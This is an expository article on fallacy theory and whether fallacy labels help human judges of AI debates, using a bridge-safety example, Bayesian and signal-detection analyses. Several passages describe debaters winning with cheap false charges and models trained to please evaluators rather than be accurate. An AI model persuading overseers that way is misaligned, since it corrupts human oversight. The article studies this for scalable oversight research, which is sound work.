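# Whether naming fallacies helps or misleads human judges of AI-generated arguments

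## Fallacies, AI debates and the human judge

A fallacy is an argument that seems to support its conclusion but does not, because it has a recurring kind of fault. Aristotle listed thirteen kinds in *Sophistical Refutations*, and later writers added many more. The common ones have names, such as "straw man" and "appeal to authority". An opponent can apply one of these names to any argument. This sometimes helps the listener notice a real fault, but it sometimes leads them to reject an argument that had nothing wrong with it.

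The same can happen when the arguers are artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several proposals for supervising capable AI models have the models argue with each other, or criticise each other's work, before a judge who decides which answer or argument to accept. The judge is usually a person, and often knows less about the subject than the models do. A model can name a fallacy quickly and sound confident in doing so, but it is far from obvious that hearing the name helps people judge better.

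### Good arguments and fallacies

*Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. For example, "The forecast is for heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella" is an argument with one premise.

According to a widely used account by the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Acceptable usually means true or likely to be true. Relevant premises give the conclusion at least some support, and sufficient premises give it enough support to justify accepting it as true, or at least as likely or plausible. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a forecast for another city is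 irrelevant, while a forecast of a slight chance of drizzle is relevant but probably not sufficient. These conditions don't require certainty, so a forecast of rain can be a good reason to carry an umbrella even on a day that turns out dry.

A fallacy fails one of these conditions while appearing to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry starts from a shorter definition: an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". According to *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, a book chapter on the theory of fallacies, an arguer may use a fallacy sincerely, because it seems strong to many people. Johnson wanted to drop "seems" from the definition, since an argument may fool one person but not another, and to require only that the mistake be frequent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more common an error is in public debate, the more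 likely it is to have a name. A rare or complicated error may not have one, so a judge who looks only for named fallacies will miss some bad arguments.

Logicians divide fallacies into formal and informal ones. A formal fallacy has a faulty logical form, whatever its subject. Aristotle's example is the inference that a man who is hot must have a fever, because people with a fever are hot. Its form is "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", and it fails because the man may be hot from running. In an informal fallacy, the fault lies outside the argument's form. Suppose one speaker holds that industrialisation causes global warming, and the other responds by refuting the much weaker claim that it causes all of humanity's ills. This is a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack. The refutation itself may be faultless, so a judge has to know what the first speaker actually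 said to see the fallacy.

### Labels, charges and false charges

*What is a logical fallacy?*, a page on the reference website Fallacy Files, points out that logicians use "fallacy" in two ways. In "ad hominem is a fallacy", it refers to a type of argument, one that attacks the arguer instead of the argument. In "your argument is a fallacy", it expresses a judgment, which can be wrong, about one particular argument.

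A *fallacy charge* is a claim, by a person or a model, that a given argument commits a fallacy. The accuser may or may not explain it. A *fallacy label* is the barest way of making a charge: the name of a fallacy attached to an argument, with no explanation. A *false charge* is a fallacy charge against a good argument. (A critic who puts the wrong fallacy's name on a bad argument has also made a mistake, though a judge who believes it at least ends up rejecting a bad argument.)

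It is easy to wrongly accuse an argument of being fallacious, because most fallacies have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument calls "reasonable counterparts". The encyclopedia's entry on informal logic gives an example from a Danish television debate about separating church and state, in which one speaker told the audience not to listen to his opponent because, he said, the opponent wanted the separation for his own sake. This attack on the person fits the textbook definition of ad hominem, but it also alleges a conflict of interest, which an audience may reasonably want to know about. Theories of fallacy differ on when such arguments are fallacious.

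Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, finds charges of formal fallacy particularly hard to sustain, because the accused has so many ways to answer them. Suppose a speaker argues that a man in hospital must have a fever because fever makes people hot and he is hot. If the speaker was assuming all along that nothing else on the ward could make a patient hot, adding that premise makes the argument valid.

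Even a correct charge of fallacy shows only that one argument fails to support its conclusion, which is less than people tend to think. The conclusion may still be true. For example, people offered invalid proofs of Fermat's last theorem for over three centuries, but the theorem is true. Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* describes the mistake of inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is fallacious. This mistake is called the *argument from fallacy* or the fallacist's fallacy, and the latter name goes back to a broader idea in David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970).

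A listener may still provisionally reject a claim if it is improbable, its supporters carry the burden of proof, and all the common arguments for it turn out to be fallacious. The mistake is to treat the failure of one argument as proof that no good argument exists.

### Why people judge arguments by AI systems

Developers already train language models on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this method, which is that people's preferences can also reflect length, persuasiveness and agreement with their own views. A model can therefore please its evaluators more without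 becoming more accurate.

This gets worse as models take on work that the evaluator cannot check unaided. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems in that situation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a common framing in which a weaker but trusted judge tries to evaluate the output of a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust yet, using the abilities of that model or others like it.

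*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, one of these methods. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to maximise its chance of winning.

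"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at every step, and doesn't need to know any of these facts beforehand. The hope is that two strong opponents will bring out whatever matters, and that the debate will end in a statement the judge can assess correctly.

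All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses the proposal, asks whether the claim holds outside domains where facts are easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Their experiment gives some reason for worry, because manipulative rhetoric shifted human verdicts toward the side that used it.

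Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical analogy. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Working alone on a question q, the algorithm can settle only easy questions. If one model may hand it a piece of evidence x, it can settle any question whose answer is quick to check once somebody has found the evidence. (Computer scientists call this class of problems NP.) Now let an opponent reply with a statement y. The first model wins if

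∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

in words, if there is some statement x that convinces the judge whatever the opponent says next. More turns make the chain longer. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

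The formula is meant only as an analogy, but it helps show what a false charge of fallacy could do. A fallacy label is one of the possible replies y. If a false label leads the judge to reject a good argument x for a true answer, x no longer wins. The first model would need another turn to rebut the charge.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper could not test this, since it involved neither people nor language. Agents competed to convince an image classifier by revealing single pixels of a picture, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later theoretical work has focused on computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of simulation steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. That removes a serious obstacle for the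 honest side, but rhetoric may still mislead a human judge.

Experimenters often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. In the usual version, Recchia and colleagues explain, the experimenters assign the side, so the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the model chooses the side.

A *critic* is a model that points out faults in another model's output or its own. Irving and colleagues recognized from the start that a flaw may be too hard for a person to judge, and that the criticism may also be flawed, in which case someone has to point that out. A false charge of fallacy is one example of flawed criticism, and debate is supposed to deal with it by letting the other side answer.

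### The engineer and the bridge

Suppose a city has to decide whether an old bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, and an official with no engineering training judges a debate between two AI models. Model A argues that the bridge can carry them and cites the city's structural engineer, who says so. Model B argues that it cannot, and replies that citing the engineer is an appeal to authority.

Whether this objection is fair depends on things neither model has mentioned. The entry on fallacies describes an appeal to authority as faulty when it relies on someone who is not an authority, or not a relevant one, or on only some of the authorities when they disagree. The entry on informal logic gives questions a listener can ask. Is the engineer credible, and an expert in this field? What exactly did the engineer say? Can we trust the engineer, do other experts agree, and does the opinion rest on evidence?

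If the engineer inspected the bridge last spring, calculated what it can bear, and had two colleagues check the figures, then model A's argument is good and model B's charge is false. But if the engineer specialises in tunnels, has never examined this bridge, and gave an opinion over the phone, the argument is weak and model B is right to attack it. Model B uses the same six words in both cases, so the official cannot tell which case this is from the fallacy's name alone.

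The label is also ambiguous, because "appeal to authority" can mean either a fallacy or the legitimate pattern of reasoning from what an expert says. As a description, model B's sentence is true even when the engineer has done everything properly. An official looking for "the most useful true thing" could credit the sentence for being true and never ask whether it was useful. Some other labels are less ambiguous. "Equivocation", a shift in the meaning of a word halfway through an argument, describes a mistake wherever it applies.

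If model A has a turn left, it can answer the charge by producing the inspection report. If model B spoke last, the official decides with the charge unanswered. A critic's charge may also go unanswered if the set-up gives the other model no right of reply. Even when model A can reply, it may look as if it has conceded the point if it stops relying on the engineer and starts talking about load tests, because in the game that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches to a different argument admits defeat.

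Model B only needs to convince the official, who has the vote, even though model A may know that the engineer inspected the bridge. The entry on argument mentions a recent explanation of why fallacies succeed, which is that speakers often aim them at a third party who does not know the details of the situation, rather than at the opponent. False charges of fallacy plausibly work the same way.

If the charge is correct and the engineer did give an opinion over the telephone, the official should give model A's argument little weight. That would not show that the bridge is too weak, and model B has offered no reason to think it is. It would be sensible to keep the lorries off until somebody produces better evidence, because the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to send them across. But in a debate with two answers, an official who rejects model A's argument will probably declare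 model B the winner, and model B's answer was that the bridge cannot carry the load. The format makes it easy to make an argument from fallacy without noticing.

Three questions follow from the example, and they can have different answers:

1. Is the charge correct? This depends on the engineer and the evidence, including how much more likely the engineer would be to approve a sound bridge than an unsound one.
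2. What does the charge do to the judge? A correct charge may leave the official unmoved, and a false one may decide the case. The official may also become warier of every argument, good ones included.
3. What does it reward the model for doing? If the verdict feeds back into training, a win teaches model B to repeat whatever won. Six words that fit any argument citing an expert are cheaper to produce than an investigation of the engineer's calculations. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, since human time is expensive. A predictor that learned from officials who fall for labels would probably fall for them too.

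## When a fallacy charge is correct

Whether model B is right to dismiss the engineer's opinion as an appeal to authority depends on what makes an argument from expert opinion good. Theorists have given several answers since 1970. They mostly agree about easy cases, such as a tunnel specialist who has never seen the bridge, but they disagree about what exactly is wrong in those cases, and so about what a critic has to show to justify the charge.

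### Hamblin and the textbook list

Students usually learn fallacies from a list in an introductory logic textbook that gives each one a name, a definition and a short invented example. The philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked this "standard treatment" in *Fallacies* (1970). He called it "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", as quoted in teaching notes from McMaster University.

The traditional definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the premises guarantee the conclusion. This definition fits formal fallacies, such as the inference from heat to fever, but not begging the question, in which an argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. "The bridge is safe, because it is safe" is valid. The definition also counts too many arguments as fallacies. No engineer's opinion guarantees that a bridge will hold, so by this standard model B could correctly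 make its charge against any argument that relies on an expert.

Hamblin proposed instead to study the dialogue as well as the argument. He described systems of rules for what a speaker may say next, given the conversation so far. Each system keeps a "commitment store", a running record of the claims each speaker has taken on. Begging the question breaks a rule of such a dialogue, even though the argument is valid.

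Hamblin's book started a research field but changed textbooks little. Hitchcock (2023), in *Textbook treatments of fallacies*, checked whether six English-language textbooks that had each reached at least a tenth edition improved on what Hamblin had described, and answered "not much". Hansen (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Fallacies*, says the main trouble is that these books still don't base their accounts of fallacies on any stated theory of good reasoning. Their readers may know the name "appeal to authority" but have no standard for deciding when such an appeal is a mistake.

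### Breaking a rule of discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst supplied one such standard in the 1980s with pragma-dialectics. It is based on an ideal "critical discussion", in which two people try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. They establish that they disagree, settle their starting points, argue, and conclude whether the defence has succeeded. A fallacy is any move that breaks one of the discussion's rules. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists ten rules. For example, discussants may not stop each other from putting forward a view or refuse to defend their own view when asked.

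On this account, "appeal to authority" covers several offences. If model A writes "take it from me, the bridge is safe", it fails to meet its obligation to defend its view. If it does defend the view, but only by praising its own qualities, it breaks the rule that a defence must be relevant. If it cites a tunnel specialist about the bridge, it breaks the rule that arguers must apply a pattern of argument correctly, because the source has to be an authority in the right field. If a critic had to say which rule model A broke, the official would have something to check.

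Whether a personal attack is a fallacy also depends on the stage of the discussion. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, illustrate this with a doctor who smokes. If a patient cites the doctor as an authority on the harm of smoking, an opponent may fairly answer that the doctor smokes. If the doctor opens the discussion by advising against smoking, the same remark is a fallacy, because it dismisses the advice before anyone has discussed it.

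The rules give less guidance on how strong an argument is. Oaksford and Hahn compare two attacks on a politician who moralises about the family: that he was once seen arguing with his wife, and that he cheats on her. Both can occur at the same stage of the same discussion, but the second is clearly stronger.

The rules may also not apply to every conversation. The philosophers Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) point out in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that candidates in a televised presidential debate are trying to win over an audience, not resolve their differences, so it seems odd to fault them for holding their ground. AI models debating each other are likewise trying to win over a judge. The rules may still suit the judge, who wants the question settled on its merits, but nobody should expect the debaters to follow them out of a shared interest in agreement.

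### Schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, analyzed arguments using common patterns he called schemes. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is presumably true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. The inference is defeasible, meaning it stands until further information defeats it. Each scheme comes with critical questions, like those the official could ask about the engineer's expertise, evidence and trustworthiness.

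The fallacy charge is correct, roughly, when model A relies on the engineer's opinion although one of these questions has a bad answer. Walton also held that the fault often lies in overstating an argument's strength. In a passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, he describes fallacies as arguments with some degree of correctness "masquerading as a much more powerful type of argument". An engineer's brief opinion over the telephone is a reason to commission an inspection, but presenting it as a reason to open the bridge tomorrow would be a fallacy in Walton's sense.

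Boudry and colleagues find this unhelpful, because too much of anything is bad by definition. The official can use the critical questions to decide what to check, but they don't settle how much weight the argument still deserves when some of the answers are mixed.

### The bridge in numbers

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, both psychologists, tried to supply that weight. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat an argument's conclusion as a hypothesis and its premises as evidence. How far the evidence should change a person's belief follows from Bayes' theorem. For a conclusion C and an argument a,

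P(C|a) = P(a|C)P(C) / [P(a|C)P(C) + P(a|¬C)P(¬C)].

Here P(C) is the prior, the person's degree of belief in the conclusion before hearing the argument, and P(C|a) is the posterior, their degree of belief afterwards. The argument contributes the *likelihood ratio*, P(a|C) divided by P(a|¬C), which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

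Suppose the official starts out thinking the bridge is as likely to be safe as not, a probability of 0.5. An independent engineer would say "safe" about 90% of safe bridges and 20% of unsafe ones. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so when she says "safe" the odds go from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 0.82. Now suppose the company that built the bridge is paying the engineer, and engineers in that position still approve 90% of safe bridges but also 70% of unsafe ones. The ratio drops to about 1.3, so her approval raises the probability only to 0.56.

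| Engineer who says "safe" | Approves safe bridges | Approves unsafe bridges | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| In the builder's pay | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Approves bridges regardless of condition | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |

These invented figures show how three arguments of identical form ("the engineer says it is safe, so it is safe") can differ in strength. They also illustrate the relevance and sufficiency conditions for a good argument. When the ratio is 1, the engineer's opinion is irrelevant. The paid engineer's opinion is relevant but plainly insufficient. Even the independent engineer's 0.82 may be insufficient to send 40-tonne lorries across, because a mistake would do so much harm, though it might be ample to let cyclists use the bridge.

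The same reasoning applies to arguments that don't involve authority. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook argument from ignorance. "This drug is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects" has a similar form but can be a good argument. Hahn and Oaksford explain that a proper toxicity test would probably detect a toxic drug, whereas nobody has a reliable test for ghosts. The existence of ghosts also has a low prior probability. For slippery slope arguments, they also consider how good or bad the outcome would be. A warning that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use is a stronger argument than a warning that it will increase listening to reggae, even if both outcomes are equally probable.

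In a later article, *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) tested whether such factors affect how people judge arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. They concluded that the Bayesian account extends to everyday argument.

The account requires numbers that are hard to get. The official doesn't know how often engineers approve unsafe bridges, and models A and B will probably disagree about it. Boudry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Bayesian approach, doubt that it can clearly identify fallacies in real cases, since the relevant facts are uncertain and open to dispute. But a critic can still use the account to work out what to argue about. "She is in the builder's pay, and engineers in that position approve most unsafe bridges" is a claim about the likelihood ratio, and the other side can contest it with evidence.

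### An experiment on personal attacks

The Bayesian and pragma-dialectical accounts make different predictions about ad hominem arguments, and Oaksford and Hahn's 2013 chapter reports an experiment that compared them.

In their model, a listener starts by assuming that a speaker is reliable, and an attack on the speaker weakens that assumption. An unreliable speaker is as likely to assert something false as something true. The attack does less damage if the listener already believed the conclusion. Suppose a reliable speaker is never wrong, and an attack cuts the probability that the speaker is reliable from nearly 1 to 0.5. A listener who gave the conclusion a probability of 0.5 before hearing the speaker would then give it 0.75 instead of 0.995. A listener who started at 0.8 would give it 0.92 instead of 0.999. If this is right, attacks on a source should matter most to the people who know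 least about the subject, which in AI debates will often be the judge.

In pragma-dialectics, a personal attack that shuts down a view before anyone has discussed it breaks the rule that discussants may advance their views freely. If people are sensitive to that rule when judging arguments, they should find attacks that break it less convincing than attacks that don't.

Thirty-two psychology undergraduates read 16 short dialogues. In one of them, a person has listened to somebody praise Ford cars and now strongly believes that Fords drive better. A friend replies that the speaker "doesn't know the first thing about cars". The dialogues covered three types of ad hominem:

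- abusive, which attacks the person directly;
- circumstantial, which points to an interest, such as a recommended contractor that belongs to the recommender's father-in-law;
- tu quoque ("you too"), which accuses the person of inconsistency.

In the control, a researcher vouches for her own scientific integrity, and the reply is that she has twice been caught tampering with results. That attack breaks no rule, because her integrity is the subject. Oaksford and Hahn also varied how strongly the first person held the opening view and whether that view agreed with the speaker under attack. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how convinced the first person should be after the attack, and later rated how strongly that person had believed the opening statement.

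On average, the attacks lowered belief in the speaker's claim from 0.50 to 0.37. When the first person had strongly accepted the claim, belief fell from 0.71 to 0.52. The three fallacious types of attack together did not differ significantly from the control, which counts against the prediction drawn from pragma-dialectics. The Bayesian model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averages across conditions.

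That last figure somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four priors by hand to fit eight averages. It is more informative that, with those priors set, the model came close to all four ratings after the attack by assuming a single drop in reliability from 0.99 to 0.5. The null result is weaker evidence, because the sample was small and each type of attack had only one scenario. Oaksford and Hahn ask for further experiments.

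The result also does not refute pragma-dialectics as a theory of what arguers ought to do. Van Eemeren and his colleagues asked people how *reasonable* such attacks were, and the ones that broke a rule were rated less reasonable. They also warned that reasonable and convincing are different things. People may well think an attack unfair and still be moved by it, which would be a problem for any scheme that relies on a judge to disregard unfair moves.

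### The Fallacy Fork

Boudry and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of theory. They pose a dilemma, the Fallacy Fork, for anyone who wants to define a type of argument that is always bad.

Arguments that meet a strict definition of a fallacy are bad, but hardly anyone makes them. "The engineer says the bridge is safe, so it cannot possibly fall" is a fallacy, and it is hard to imagine a competent debater saying it. A looser definition covers arguments that people do make, such as "the engineer says the bridge is safe, so it probably is". But many of those are reasonable, and the definition leaves out the facts needed to tell which.

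The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, quoted in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, say that most fallacies on the usual list are "fallacious except when they are not". *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this") is the mistake of inferring that one event caused another merely because it came first. One person takes a homeopathic pill, recovers from a cold three days later and credits the pill. Another eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The two inferences have the same form, but the second is sensible because mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea. A homeopathic dilution has no plausible way of curing anything, and colds go away anyway. It is also reasonable to be warier of a drug trial if the manufacturer paid the researchers, even though the objection is to the researchers and not to their data.

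Speakers can also leave the bad argument unstated. Someone who mentions that an opponent is on a drug company's payroll has only reported a fact. The audience draws the conclusion, and the speaker can deny having meant it. A critic who calls this a fallacy must first attribute an argument to the speaker, and may attribute a cruder one than the speaker had in mind.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that using the word "fallacy" in ordinary conversation is like name-calling, and they give examples of people using the labels against well-supported science. A creationist author accused defenders of evolution of appeals to authority, ad hominem arguments and straw men. Opponents of climate science have called it "post hoc" to attribute warming to carbon emissions and "ad populum" (an appeal to popularity) to mention expert consensus. Boudry and colleagues would keep the questions that fallacy theory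 has taught people to ask and drop the labels. A listener who suspects an ad hominem should ask why this trait of the speaker matters here, since there may be a good reason.

Boudry came to this view partly through teaching. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)* (2026), he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see them everywhere and "hurled labels" instead of engaging with the arguments, and most of the fallacies they reported did not hold up when examined more closely. This is one teacher's recollection, but it describes false charges by people who had just studied a list of fallacies.

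### Replies from defenders

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about pseudoscience, accepts that the fork exists but not that it makes fallacies rare. In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017), he argues that bad arguments fall in a "sweet spot" between its prongs, qualified just enough to sound reasonable but still plainly fallacious. His examples are people who infer from an unexplained light in the sky that they saw an alien spacecraft, and people who credit acupuncture because they felt better afterwards. He also accuses Boudry of the false continuum fallacy, which rejects a distinction because it has no sharp boundary. For example, some people are definitely tall even though no sharp line separates tall people from short people.

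Boudry replied that his critics kept saying fallacies were everywhere but hardly ever cited a real one. One reader's list of post hoc fallacies included the link between asbestos and cancer, even though asbestos does cause cancer.

Ariel, in *The Fallacy Guide*, questions whether artificial textbook examples show that fallacies are rare in real life, since fallacies may only seem rare because textbook authors invent their examples. Hahn and Oaksford's account of arguments from ignorance supports her, because it implies that the absence of real cases from a book is good evidence of their rarity only if the author looked hard for them. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* objects to explaining fallacies away by presuming that people are basically rational and reinterpreting whatever they say until it makes sense. It recommends a modest principle of charity and attention to the details of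 what the person said.

Other defenders want to repair the theory. Aikin concedes much of the criticism and sees it as a reason for reform. *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) argues that attempts to identify fallacies often confuse describing an argument with evaluating it, and proposes a two-tier procedure to prevent this. The label "appeal to authority" makes this confusion easy because it has two meanings.

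Boudry and Novella disagree about how common clear-cut fallacies are. That is an empirical question, and neither offers a count. Their disagreement matters less for fallacy labels, because neither writer would accept a label alone as proof of anything. Novella also insists that a fair charge depends on context, that almost any argument can look like a fallacy to a motivated critic, and that people should use the list of fallacies mainly to check their own thinking.

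### What a correct charge leaves standing

Now suppose model B is right. The official had heard that an independent engineer approved the bridge, and put the probability that it was safe at 0.82. Model B then shows that the engineer never examined the bridge and approves 90% of bridges whatever their condition. Her approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the official's probability should return to 0.5.

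The official's belief that the bridge is safe should not fall below 0.5. It was 0.5 before the official heard from the engineer, and it should return there now that the official has learned her opinion carries no information. Oaksford and Hahn's model gives the same result, since a completely unreliable source leaves belief at the prior. To lower the belief further, model B would need evidence that is more probable if the bridge is unsafe than if it is safe, such as a crack in a girder. Model B's charge concerns only the engineer, so it provides no such evidence.

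The argument from fallacy is tempting here because the official's belief that the bridge is safe has fallen by 0.32, and losing a reason to think it safe is easily mistaken for gaining a reason to think it unsafe. At 0.5 the official can still keep heavy lorries off, but has no grounds to certify the bridge as dangerous and pay for its demolition. Pragma-dialectics makes a similar distinction. A party whose defence fails may not go on maintaining its view, but an opponent who holds the opposite view has to defend that view too.

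Belief should drop below the prior in two situations. In the first, the source's approval is evidence against the claim. If owners tend to hire a compliant engineer only when they expect an honest one to refuse, 60% of safe bridges and 80% of unsafe ones might have her approval. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, and hearing "safe" should lower the official's belief to 0.43. To establish this, model B would have to show that unsafe bridges are more likely than safe ones to have her approval, which is a much stronger claim than that her approval is worthless as evidence.

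The other situation arises when a capable debater can find nothing better than a worthless argument. Suppose model A would find a strong argument for 80% of safe bridges and, because it is persuasive, for 30% of unsafe ones. If it finds nothing better than the argument about the engineer, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the official's belief should fall to 0.22. This is an argument from ignorance, and as with the toxicity test, its strength depends on how thorough the search was. If model A had only one short turn, or no access to the inspection records, its failure to find a better argument is very weak evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

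## How to measure whether a label helps

If people reject more fallacious arguments with labels than without them, the labels may have improved their judgement or only made them suspicious of every argument. Either effect would increase the number of fallacious arguments rejected, so that number alone isn't enough to show that the labels help.

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a misinformation experiment in which participants watched a video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy, and then had to identify the technique in a statement that used it. They did better than people who had not seen the video. However, every statement in the test was manipulative, so the experiment could not show whether the viewers would also have found manipulation in honest statements. *How to Think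 About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring how well people discern true from false content. A test of fallacy labels likewise needs good arguments as well as fallacious ones.

### Discrimination and response bias

Let H be the share of fallacious arguments that a judge rejects, and F the share of good arguments that the same judge rejects. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell a signal from noise, turns these two shares into separate measures of *discrimination* (d′) and *response bias* (c):

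d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Larger proportions give positive values, such as z(0.8) = 0.84, and smaller ones give negative values, such as z(0.3) = −0.52.

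The theory assumes that each argument leaves the judge with an impression of how bad it is. Impressions vary, but fallacious arguments seem worse on average, and the judge rejects anything that seems worse than some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the average impressions that fallacious and good arguments make. If it is zero, the judge cannot tell them apart. c shows where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that the judge is quick to reject. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, apply the same formulas to news, and stress that a given influence can change either measure without changing the other. (They count accepting a true item as a hit, so in their work a negative c means that someone is quick to believe.)

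Here are three invented cases. The last two columns give the share of all arguments that the judges classify correctly, first if half the arguments are fallacious and then if 30% are.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c | Correct, half fallacious | Correct, 30% fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 65% | 67% |
| Labels that breed distrust | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 59% |
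| Labels that inform | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 73% |

An experimenter who tested only fallacious arguments would see H rise from 60% to 80% with either kind of label and conclude that both help. Yet the labels that make judges more distrustful hardly change d′. Judges who only lowered their cut-off until they rejected 80% of fallacious arguments would also reject about 53% of good ones, which is close to the rate for judges given these labels. If most arguments are good, such labels make judges less accurate than they were without labels.

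The informative labels also change c, even though the judges reject no more good arguments than before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) warn in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that a change in response bias may not mean that people have moved their cut-off, because their impressions of the items may have changed instead. Experimenters should therefore report H and F alongside d′ and c.

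A one-sided test can mislead badly. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 96.2% of AI-generated images, while human observers identified 84.7%. A test that used only those images would have put the model ahead. But the model accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, while people accepted 85.7%. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the people.

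Warnings may have a similar effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about fact-checking and media literacy tips, based on three survey experiments with 6,127 people. Researchers disagree about games that teach people to spot fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in five earlier studies that players became more distrustful but no better at telling true news from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues) covers 33 experiments with games and videos, and reports that people got better at telling the two apart, with no added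 bias.

### When judges give ratings

Many experiments ask people to rate items on a scale, say from 1 to 7, and then compare the average ratings of good and bad items. Higham and colleagues show that the difference between these averages depends on how people use the scale, as well as on how well they tell the items apart. They modelled people rating true and false news, keeping discrimination fixed at one standard deviation and changing only the use of the scale. The average ratings of true and false items differed by 1.00 when people used the whole scale, by 1.18 when they were reluctant to give high ratings, and by 2.18 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. A label that made judges use more extreme ratings could therefore appear to double their discernment even if it didn't improve it.

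Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve for fallacies, an experimenter calculates H and F using each point on the scale as the cut-off for rejection, then plots H against F. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who rates every fallacious argument below every good one. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a judge's harshness or preference for extreme ratings makes little difference. The area varied by only 0.019 across the three modelled cases.

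### A charge as testimony

A fallacy label without an explanation gives the official judging the bridge debate no reason to doubt the engineer. The official does learn that model B chose to make the charge, which is a kind of testimony. Its value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which model B calls fallacious arguments fallacious divided by the rate at which it calls good arguments fallacious.

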